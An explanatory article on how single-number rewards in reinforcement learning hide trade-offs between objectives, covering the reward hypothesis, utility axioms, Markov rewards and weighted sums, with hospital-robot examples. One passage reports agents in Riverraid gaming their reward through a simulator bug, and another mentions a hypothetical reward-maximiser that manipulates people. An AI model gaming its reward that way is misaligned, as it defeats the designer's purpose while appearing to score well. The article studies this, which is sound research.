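# Single-number rewards and losses: how they hide trade-offs and how small changes in them alter behaviour

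## What rewards, losses and trade-offs are, and the argument about single numbers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go and chess, to control robots and, more recently, to shape the answers of large language models.

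Suppose a robot carries parcels between the wings of a hospital, and its owners want it to be fast, to avoid bumping into people and to be cheap to run. Each of these wishes is an objective. The robot's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as a 90% chance of turning left at a certain junction when the lobby is busy. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a single reward to train the policy, so the designer has to combine the three objectives. One way is to subtract 1 point for every minute a delivery takes, 10 points for every bump and 1 point for every cent of electricity.

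The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes three steps after the first is multiplied by 0.9³, or about 0.73. The robot examples below use γ = 1, so the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

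Suppose the robot reaches a junction where it can go through the lobby or down a service corridor. Each choice has an action value, written Q, which is the return expected from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest Q.

Much of machine learning outside reinforcement learning uses a loss instead, a measure of a model's error that training is meant to reduce. A loss differs from a reward mostly in sign. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) equates the reward with −1 times the cost that engineers minimise in motion planning and control theory. A loss can also combine several aims. If the loss for the robot's camera software counts both missed people and false alarms, it needs a weight that sets how many false alarms are as bad as one missed person.

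Sometimes nobody can write the reward down, but people can still tell which of two behaviours they prefer. Designers then train a reward model on such judgements, from humans or another AI, to score new behaviour with one number. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. If the reward model gives two clips of behaviour the scores a and b, the Bradley-Terry formula converts them into the probability that a person prefers the second clip, eᵇ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Scores of 1 and 2 give 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 if they preferred the second clip and 1.31 if they preferred the first.

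### Trade-offs and exchange rates

All the rewards so far are scalar, meaning each is a single number. A vector reward is a list with one number for each objective, so time, bumps and electricity are recorded separately. The table gives invented averages for three routes the robot could take, with the total under the designer's rule in the last column.

| Route | Minutes | Bumps per trip | Electricity (cents) | Total |
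|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | −13 |
| Service corridor | 9 | 0.1 | 3 | −13 |
| Loading yard | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | −18 |

There is no reason to send the robot through the loading yard, because the lobby is faster and cheaper and causes no more bumps. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls this Pareto dominance: one option is at least as good as another on every objective and better on at least one. An option that no other option dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the set of such options is the Pareto front. Here the front consists of the lobby and the corridor, and the choice between them is a trade-off because doing better on one objective means doing worse on another.

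The vectors alone don't determine that choice. A scalarisation is any rule that turns several scores into one number, and so ranks all the options. The designer's rule is a linear scalarisation, or weighted sum. Hayes and colleagues define each weight as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to the total, so the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between their objectives. At 10 points per bump and 1 point per minute, one extra bump is worth accepting if it saves more than ten minutes.

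### Where the dispute comes from

The idea that one number is enough is called the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits the hypothesis to the computer scientists Richard Sutton (2004) and Michael Littman (2017). Michael Bowling, with Martin, Abel and Dabney, later set out conditions that a goal has to meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than simply calling it true or false.

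Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) went further in *Reward is enough*, hypothesising that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and social skills to mislead thieves. A footnote distinguishes this hypothesis from the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can represent goals at all. The paper says little about trade-offs beyond noting that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". It also suggests that many different rewards would produce much the same abilities. Even if that is true, the choice of reward could still greatly affect what an agent does with those abilities.

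Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They objected to the assumption that the reward is a single number, not to reward maximisation itself. They argued for vector rewards, partly because weighted sums restrict which compromises an agent can find and partly because they thought scalar rewards were too risky for powerful systems.

Researchers still disagree about the reward hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions that need rethinking. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) favours separate objectives but concedes that having several drives does not refute the hypothesis, since a fixed function can combine them into one scalar. In lecture slides, Sutton proposes that reward is a sufficient way to formulate goals, and acknowledges that many people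 still think it is not enough. In a 2025 passage quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Silver and Sutton themselves wrote that a single reward signal does not on the surface suit a general AI that users can steer. They proposed a reward that adapts under the user's guidance.

### The argument in five premises

The worry about single numbers does not depend on whether a suitable reward exists in principle. It concerns what happens when people write one in practice:

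1. Most tasks have several objectives that conflict.
2. A single number fixes an exchange rate between them, whether or not anyone chose it.
3. Nobody can read that rate off the total score.
4. The policy that maximises the number can change abruptly when its definition changes slightly.
5. Training moves the system towards that policy.

Conclusion: a system's behaviour can depend on choices that nobody examined.

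Conflicting objectives are common outside board games. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, a reservoir operator wants to store water for farmers, but a fuller reservoir raises the risk of flooding. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car.

Premise 2 is a claim about arithmetic. If the hospital designer forgets bumps, the reward still contains a rate for them, which is zero. If a colleague starts recording time in seconds without changing the weights, a bump that used to be worth ten minutes is now worth ten seconds.

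Some designers deliberately set the rate at which one goal trades against another. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes agents that search for information before they answer a question. Their reward is answer quality plus 0.25 times retrieval progress, both scored from 0 to 1. The best search therefore adds a quarter as much as a perfect answer, and a perfect answer always scores higher than a worthless one, even if the worthless one followed a better search. The designers tried several coefficients on 3,840 saved runs before choosing this one.

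In research on self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues found much less deliberation. Eight research teams told them how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights or the terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues also found that seven of nine published reward functions gave a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked.

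They then worked out how much crash risk each function tolerates. The method is to find the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked come out equal:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total for each outcome. None of the nine functions set a stricter standard than a rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The most cautious would still favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. A designer might also be lenient on purpose, because a harsh penalty early in training can teach a car never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty could start small and rise to its true value as the driving improves.

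They could do this calculation because they had the formulas, but premise 3 is about someone who sees only the total. In the table, the lobby and the corridor both score −13, although one causes five times as many bumps as the other, so the hospital could not tell from a log of −13s which route its robot was taking. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that smashes a vase and is asked why it did not swerve. An agent with a single value can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. An agent with separate objectives could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute the estimate or the importance given to the dog. Adikari and colleagues likewise argue that merging human feedback on several criteria into one number obscures the trade-offs between them.

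The robot also illustrates premise 4. With a penalty of 9.9 points per bump, the lobby scores −12.95 and the corridor −12.99. With a penalty of 10.1, the lobby scores −13.05 and the corridor −13.01. This 2% increase in one weight moves the best policy from the lobby to the corridor and cuts bumps from one every two trips to one every ten. But raising the penalty from 2 to 9 would not change the best policy, because the lobby scores higher throughout that range.

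*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) shows the pattern in its simplest form. If the reward is c times the agent's position, the agent should go right for any positive c and left for any negative c. The best policy changes at zero, and almost everywhere else a small change in c makes no difference. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, applies the same reasoning to language models, where many different answers can have nearly equal value. Premise 4 uses the word "can" because the effect requires two options that have similar totals but lead to very different behaviour.

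Premise 5 links the best policy in theory to a real system. Knox and colleagues describe many learning algorithms, roughly, as a loop that estimates the current policy's score and then uses the estimate to choose a new policy. If trips through the lobby bring slightly higher returns, training makes the robot slightly more likely to go that way, and the loop repeats. The premise is only that training moves the policy toward higher returns, and it holds even if the robot never reaches the best policy.

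Together, the premises describe a designer who sets the penalty for a bump at 9 because it looks about right. The robot learns to use the lobby, where it bumps into somebody on every second trip, and no other route scores higher. The penalty makes one bump count the same as nine minutes, although nobody decided that it should.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse with it

People often discuss this argument together with other ways a reward can fail. They usually distinguish the proxy reward, which is used in training, from the true reward, which is what the designer wanted. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy in a way that fails the designer's purpose, and the term covers several different faults.

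A reward can measure the wrong thing altogether. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes this from giving the right things the wrong weights, using the example of a city that wants short commutes and low acceleration in its road traffic. A proxy reward that counts both but gives acceleration too little weight is misweighted. One that replaces commute time with average speed uses a different quantity for the same idea. One that monitors only the highways has the wrong scope, and congestion can move to local streets. The argument about single numbers is about misweighting. Changing the weights would not fix other faults, such as a hospital bump sensor that fails to register wheelchairs.

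A reward that omits an objective can be described as having either the wrong measures or the wrong weights. Pan and colleagues classify a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost as a case of wrong measures, but it is equally a sum in which political cost has a weight of zero.

The other claim is that the system exploits a bug. Pan and colleagues trained agents to fly a plane in the video game Riverraid and rewarded them for surviving long while shooting little. Some agents earned a high reward by exploiting a simulator fault that held the plane still at the start while the level kept advancing. Repairing the simulator would fix this without changing the exchange rate between survival and shooting. The hospital robot in the lobby, by contrast, has working sensors and no software fault, and it takes the route with the highest reward.

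## When a goal can be written as a single reward

Designers can choose a suitable reward only if one exists. Silver and colleagues are optimistic that one does. They write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as "different trade-offs over time, and risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities".

The discount factor sets how the hospital robot weighs early rewards against late ones. With γ = 0.9, the robot prefers 10 points now to 12 points two steps later, because the later reward is worth only 12 × 0.9² = 9.72. With γ = 0.95, the later reward is worth 10.83, so the robot waits for it. The hospital could also make the robot avoid risk by scoring each shift as the square root of the number of parcels delivered. Nine parcels for certain then score 3, while an even chance of 20 parcels or none scores about 2.24 on average. The robot therefore chooses the certain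 nine, although the gamble would deliver 10 parcels on average.

The best example from Silver and colleagues is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. AlphaZero learned to balance attack against defence, and influence over the board against secure territory, without anyone specifying how much of one to give up for the other. Training could find these balances because attack and defence matter in Go only as means of winning. Some apparent conflicts between objectives therefore disappear once someone specifies the goal they serve. The hospital has no such goal, because it wants deliveries to be fast and visitors not to be bruised, and neither is merely a means to the other.

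Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept in their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, that maximising one number could produce knowledge, learning and imitation. They doubt that it accounts for the full complexity of human language, where a speaker may want to persuade a listener without losing their trust. The two groups also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a special case, and argue that solving the general problem will solve the special cases too. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors also handle scalars. They are right about the mathematics, but the extra generality is useful only if some goals have no scalar equivalent.

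### Four axioms and a theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s which preferences a single number can represent. They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate the axioms with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

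1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is equally happy with either. You may like an apple exactly as much as a banana, but you can't have no view.
2. Transitivity: if you prefer the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate, you prefer the apple to the chocolate.
3. Independence: mixing two options with the same third option does not change which is better. If you prefer the apple to the banana, you also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identical coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
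4. Continuity: if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when a utility function represents them. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected number.

The continuity axiom lets us turn preferences into numbers. We can give the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. If you would swap the banana for a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, but not if the apple were any less likely, the banana has a utility of 0.7. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer, but once we choose them, your preferences determine every other utility.

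The theorem applies no matter how many things a person cares about. A hospital manager may care about time, bumps and electricity, and as long as the manager's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms, a single number can represent those preferences. The manager's choices then imply exchange rates between the three, even if the manager has never stated them.

### From whole runs to single steps

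A utility for a whole run is not yet a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues apply the axioms to histories, which are sequences of everything an agent observes and does. They point out that the four axioms already guarantee a reward of a sort. After each step, pay the agent the change in utility:

reward = utility of the history with the new step − utility of the history before it

Over a run, these rewards add up to the utility of the full history, but each one can depend on everything that came before it. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to visit each ward once per shift, with 10 points for a first visit and none for a repeat. The reward for entering Ward 3 then depends on whether the robot has already been there that shift. In general, computing such a reward requires a complete memory of the past, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited resources may be unable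 to do it.

Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to guarantee such a reward. Roughly, putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the gap between their utilities by a factor γ that depends only on that step. Suppose two histories have utilities of 10 and 4, and a step has a reward of 2 and a γ of 0.5. With that step in front, the histories are worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 and 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. The step halves the gap from 6 to 3, and the axiom requires it to halve the gap between any other two histories too.

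The axiom itself has to be about preferences, since utilities come later. If t is the step and A and B are the histories, a person must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t then A with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise B
- t then B with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise A

In the example, both lotteries have an expected utility of 6. If γ is 1, each lottery is a fair coin toss, and the axiom means a person does not care which of the two histories the extra step delays.

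The ward example breaks this axiom. A visit to Ward 3 and a visit to Ward 4 are each worth 10 points, so the gap between them is zero. If each follows an earlier visit to Ward 3, the totals become 10 and 20. The gap is now 10, and multiplying zero by any factor cannot give 10.

Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

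utility(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) × utility(history)

They also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The discount may vary from step to step, which lets one formula cover plain sums, discounted sums and tasks that end. By the theorem, the reward hypothesis is true of exactly the goals that meet the five conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* argues that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey the axioms, and should know what might be lost by doing so.

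### Hard cases for the four older axioms

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* borrows a problem from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. In the same way, there may be no answer to whether happiness is better than justice, or a walk on the beach better than breakfast, until someone specifies a purpose. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If you were indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, adding a free coffee to the walk would make you prefer it, but it might not if you couldn't compare them.

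A robot has to do something, so its policy will choose between outcomes even if its owner never compared them. But to write that choice as a scalar reward, the designer has to invent the comparison, and the resulting reward looks the same as one that records a real preference.

Transitivity is harder to attack. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can contain a cycle, but some reasonable-looking ways of combining objectives do produce one. Suppose the hospital prefers whichever of two routes is better on most of its three objectives:

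| Route | Minutes | Bumps per trip | Electricity (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Basement | 8 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Garden | 10 | 0.3 | 2 |

The bridge beats the basement on time and electricity, the basement beats the garden on time and bumps, and the garden beats the bridge on bumps and electricity. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, but in this case the hospital should probably change its rule rather than give up on scores.

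People often violate independence when they choose between risky options. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a certain $1 million over a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too.

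*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* is too broad in concluding that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives. The square-root rule for parcels is risk-averse, but it obeys independence because it gives every outcome a number and then takes the average. Independence rules out a preference for certainty as such. Silver and colleagues are therefore right about some kinds of risk aversion. However, even the square-root rule breaks the fifth axiom, because the first parcel adds 1 to the score and the second only 0.41, so the robot has to keep count.

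Limits can also violate independence. Suppose the hospital wants as many deliveries as possible with an average of no more than two bumps per hour. A careful plan makes three deliveries and one bump per hour, and a brisk plan makes five deliveries and three bumps. The hospital prefers the careful plan because the brisk one exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot follows the chosen plan or a slow one with one delivery and no bumps per hour. The brisk plan then averages three deliveries and 1.5 bumps per hour, while the careful plan averages two deliveries and 0.5 bumps. Both meet the limit, so the hospital switches to the brisk plan. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained objectives do not always fit their account of goals.

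### Outcomes that no probability makes acceptable

Continuity fails if an outcome is so bad that nobody should accept any chance of it. Suppose the hospital thinks this about the robot killing a patient. It prefers a six-minute delivery to a nine-minute one, and prefers either to a death. Continuity requires some gamble between a six-minute delivery and a death to be exactly as good as the nine-minute delivery. A scalar reward always implies such a gamble. With 1 point per minute saved and a penalty of a million points for a death, the robot would accept any added risk of death below three in a million to save three minutes. A larger penalty would lower that threshold, but not to zero.

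In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that, without assuming continuity, expected utility still represents preferences that satisfy the other three axioms, but each utility may be a vector. These vectors are ranked in lexicographic order, which means by their first entries, with the second entries used only to break ties. For example, (3, 0) beats (2, 1000).

Hausner's theorem does not specify how many entries the vector needs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, found a simple condition under which it needs two. Their Safety First axiom labels one outcome unsafe and ranks every lottery with any chance of it, however small, below every lottery with none. They keep continuity for choices among safe outcomes. The unsafe outcome then has the utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has the utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary scalar.

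A lottery with a one-third chance of the unsafe outcome, a one-half chance of a safe outcome worth 8 and a one-sixth chance of a safe outcome worth 4 has an expected utility of (−0.33, 4.67). A lottery with a one-quarter chance of the unsafe outcome and safe outcomes worth 0 scores (−0.25, 0) and ranks higher because the unsafe outcome is less likely. Over several steps, Shakerinava and colleagues multiply each reward by the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so 10 points earned just before a stretch with a 10% chance of the unsafe outcome count as 9.

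This proves that some coherent preferences need more than one number, and Vamplew and colleagues cite lexicographic orders to make the same point. But perhaps few people have such preferences. Every trip through a hospital carries a tiny risk of a fatal accident, so a robot that followed Safety First would never leave its cupboard if staying there were perfectly safe. Someone who calls a death unacceptable at any probability may really accept a very high exchange rate between deaths and other goals, which a scalar can represent.

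Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives that must never be traded off could be less common in practice, and that learning with ranked objectives remains difficult. They also note that a single reward may be enough for a particular task in a known, fixed environment. For example, if a robot has a finite list of plans whose risks differ by at least one in a million, and whose other rewards never differ by more than 100 points, any penalty above 100 million points always ranks the safer plan first.

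### Goals that depend on the past

The fifth axiom fails in much more ordinary cases. Abel and colleagues looked for tasks that no Markov reward can express, and found one in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction. The direction can be north, east, south or west, and all four policies should be equally good and better than any policy that mixes directions.

A smaller example shows why this is impossible. Suppose the robot passes through two corridors and must keep to the same side in both, though either side will do. If left-left and right-right are both optimal, left and right must have the same action value in each corridor. But then left-right is also optimal, and the hospital wanted to forbid it. To rule it out, the reward in the second corridor would have to depend on what the robot did in the first.

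The designer has two easy workarounds. One is to reward keeping left, which produces acceptable behaviour but no longer treats the two sides as equally good. The other is to add the side chosen in the first corridor to the robot's description of its situation and reward keeping to that side. Bowling and colleagues trace this kind of failure to the fifth axiom and report that later work by Abel and others resolved it with a similar addition. They are less troubled by another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which the task depends on what an agent would do in a situation it never reaches, because they argue that two policies that always produce identical histories serve a goal equally well.

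Tasks that no Markov reward can express also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested in small environments. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal. The proportion of sets with such a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. Modal tasks concern what an agent is able to do.

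Combining objectives can create a dependence on the past that none of them has alone. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play pays 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work pays 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

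| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same table and again puts off work for a day. It ends up playing every day, the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if a combined preference obeys the four older axioms, and is indifferent whenever every separate preference is indifferent, its utility must be a weighted sum with fixed weights. Pitis adds the requirement that today's preferences about tomorrow match the preferences the agent will have tomorrow. But a one-day delay multiplies the value of play by 0.5 and the value of work by 0.9. No single discount factor can account for both, so the weights cannot stay fixed.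 They can if the two discount factors are equal.

Pitis solves this by letting the weights change with the discount factors. After a day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while one more day of play is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective, but its preferences on the first day govern everything it does later. Pitis considers that a poor way to serve several generations of people and proposes letting old preferences fade gradually.

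### Hunger, thirst and pain

Vamplew and colleagues think that animals show the need for several rewards. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and the body has separate systems for each. Even salt has several signals, from taste receptors, sensations of eating and detectors that monitor the blood. Vamplew and colleagues find no chemical that could serve as a universal reward. Dopamine comes closest, but they describe it as a signal that a reward was unexpected, so a reward the animal fully expects does not release it. Some brain regions may represent different goods in a common currency, but the relative values of those goods keep changing, because food is worth more to a hungry animal and drink to a thirsty one.

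Even if an animal's trade-off between needs changes, a single reward may still describe it. If the description of the animal's situation includes how hungry and thirsty it is, one fixed formula can give food a high value before a meal and a low value after it. Different time scales are a better argument against a single reward. Pitis's result implies that if an animal discounts pain and hunger at different rates, adding them with fixed weights would make its plans inconsistent.

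Defenders of scalar reward can also point to evolution, which produced all these drives while selecting only for reproductive success. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution has a single objective but distinguish it from the objectives of the animals it produced. An animal doesn't need to represent reproduction as a goal to seek food, warmth and sex.

The blog post *Reward Is Not Enough* makes the same distinction and argues that the Silver hypothesis is trivial if it is about evolution and mostly false if it is about learning within a lifetime. One of its examples is a young bird learning to sing. The part of the brain that controls the notes should get more reward when the song sounds better, but the part that decides whether to practise should get more reward for practising when the song sounds worse, because a bad singer needs more practice. According to the post, bird brains solve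 this by sending different signals to the two parts.

In another example, a camper wakes to a scuttling noise, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. If one signal trained his whole brain to avoid repeating the experience, he might learn not to go camping, but he might also learn not to open his eyes or not to recognise spiders. These examples are good evidence that several training signals can be useful inside one agent. The agent's overall goal could still be a scalar, because evolution selected the signals by a single standard.

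### Whether anyone can write the reward down

A suitable reward can exist even if nobody is able to find it. Silver and colleagues note that, in principle, a designer can choose a reward to induce any behaviour. For example, the designer could give the robot 1 point whenever it does what a perfect robot would do. But this requires knowing what a perfect robot would do, which is what the designer hoped to learn. Similarly, Vamplew and colleagues point out that someone can describe a squirrel as maximising "survival" without knowing how to construct a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

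Bowling and colleagues give a method for constructing a reward when preferences satisfy their axioms. The method sorts single steps, and pairs of repeated steps, from worst to best. For each one, it then finds the probability of getting the best rather than the worst that would make a gamble between those two equally good. It calculates a step's discount by comparing the value of taking the step once with the value of taking it twice in a row. If those values are 2 and 3, the discount is 0.5.

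The computation is fast, but someone has to supply the preferences. A robot with 1,000 possible observations and 10 actions has 10,000 kinds of step, which means about 20,000 items to sort. Sorting them takes nearly 300,000 comparisons, and finding each break-even probability to the nearest percent takes about 140,000 more. The total is more than 400,000 questions about gambles between bumps and delays, which is more than any hospital manager will answer.

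Abel and colleagues have a different method, which finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. It requires a full description of the environment and of which policies are acceptable. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who does not know which building the robot will work in may therefore be unable to write a correct reward.

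Some rewards are easy to write. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns 1 point for every round pebble it collects and suggest that it might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even found a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this example to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips.

They recommend specifying each objective separately, which they expect to be easier than designing a single reward that captures them all. An agent that learns about the objectives separately can also adapt quickly if its owners change their priorities. The hospital would still have to decide how to trade off its objectives before the robot chose between the lobby and the corridor.

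## How a weighted sum hides a trade-off

A goal that satisfies the axioms has a scalar utility, but the axioms do not say that this utility is a weighted sum of scores for speed, safety and cost. Designers mostly use a weighted sum anyway. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes linear scalarisation as by far the most popular choice for decision problems with several objectives, and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many methods that look more elaborate still rely on it. The rule is

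total = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

where each V is the expected return on one objective and each w is its weight. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, require the weights to be positive and to add up to 1. This loses nothing, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. The hospital's weights of 1, 10 and 1 for minutes, bumps and cents become 1/12, 10/12 and 1/12.

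A weighted sum is convenient because weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up gives the same result as adding up each objective's rewards and then weighting the totals. A designer can therefore combine the objectives at every step and train the agent with any ordinary algorithm.

A weighted sum is sometimes the right rule. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that produces several minerals, each with a market price per kilo. If the owner wants only money, the prices are the correct weights, and the total includes everything the owner cares about.

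### What the total conceals

Suppose a company scores versions of a chatbot from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and for safety, with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety. One point of helpfulness then makes up for four points of safety. This exchange rate is the same at every level, so a fall in safety from 4 to 0 lowers the total by 0.8, the same as a fall from 10 to 6. The company may think a safety score of 0 would be a disaster, but no choice of weights can express that. Vamplew and colleagues have a similar doubt about perception. An agent can make fewer mistakes by putting more effort into gathering information, and they see no reason why the exchange rate between effort and mistakes should be constant.

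People also find it hard to state an exchange rate in advance. Roijers and colleagues imagine a new train line that would make a transport system more efficient but block a beautiful view. Planners could estimate the value of the view from house prices, but it is usually easier to choose between actual plans than to put a number on the view's beauty before seeing the plans.

Even if the company chooses its weights carefully, different combinations of scores can give the same total, as with the hospital's lobby and corridor. The total can also rise while one score falls sharply. With equal weights, an update that moves a chatbot from (5, 5) to (10, 2) raises the total from 5 to 6, while safety falls by more than half. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a scalar reward alone cannot show whether a model stayed safe by becoming less useful or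 became useful by violating a firm rule.

In that update, a five-point gain in helpfulness offset a three-point loss in safety. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain can offset any loss, however serious. Bao and colleagues object that a high score on one value can therefore mask a critical violation of another.

Letting a gain on one objective offset a loss on another can be reasonable. Knox and colleagues consider a car whose reward penalises both fuel use and collisions. The fuel penalty could discourage the car from accelerating out of danger. But if the weights are correct, the collision penalty is so much larger that the fuel penalty hardly affects how often the car crashes. Limiting how much one objective can add to the total also helps, as in the reward for the search agents described earlier.

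Scott and Antonsson, in *Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design*, consider a family of formulas beyond the weighted sum, which differ in how far a good score can compensate for a bad one. For example, the company could multiply the two scores instead of adding them. A chatbot with (10, 0) would get 0 and one with (5, 5) would get 25. Both rules treat helpfulness and safety as equally important, but under multiplication no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of 0.

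### Why a weight means nothing without units

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a vacuuming robot whose objectives come in different units: square feet for area cleaned, kilowatt-hours for energy and newtons for motor effort. Suppose such a robot earns 1 point per square foot and loses 5 points per watt-hour. A colleague then converts the areas to square metres but leaves the weights unchanged.

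| Plan | Area | Energy | Total with square feet | Total with square metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough clean | 600 sq ft (55.7 m²) | 60 Wh | 300 | −244.3 |
| Quick clean | 400 sq ft (37.2 m²) | 30 Wh | 250 | −112.8 |
| Stay on the charger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan changes from a thorough clean to no cleaning at all, even though the robot, the floor and the weights stay the same. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that practitioners have to find weights by trial and error to make sure a robot puts its task ahead of saving energy.

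The range of each score matters as much as its unit. If the company's chatbots score from 0 to 10 on helpfulness but only from 8 to 9 on safety, then with equal weights of 0.5, helpfulness can change the total by up to 5 points and safety by only half a point.

One fix is to rescale each objective so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1, but then the winner can depend on options that nobody would choose. For example, if we ignore electricity, the hospital's lobby (6 minutes and 0.5 bumps) and service corridor (9 minutes and 0.1 bumps) tie at 0.5 with equal weights, because each is best on one objective and worst on the other. Adding a route through the car park that takes 24 minutes and causes 0.5 bumps breaks the tie, even though that route is slower than the lobby and causes just as many bumps. The slowest time is now 24 minutes, so the corridor's 9 minutes scores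 0.83 instead of 0, and the corridor beats the lobby by 0.92 to 0.5.

Overlapping objectives can also distort the weights. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. A dent in the car counts towards both, so the reward gives damage more weight than either penalty alone would.

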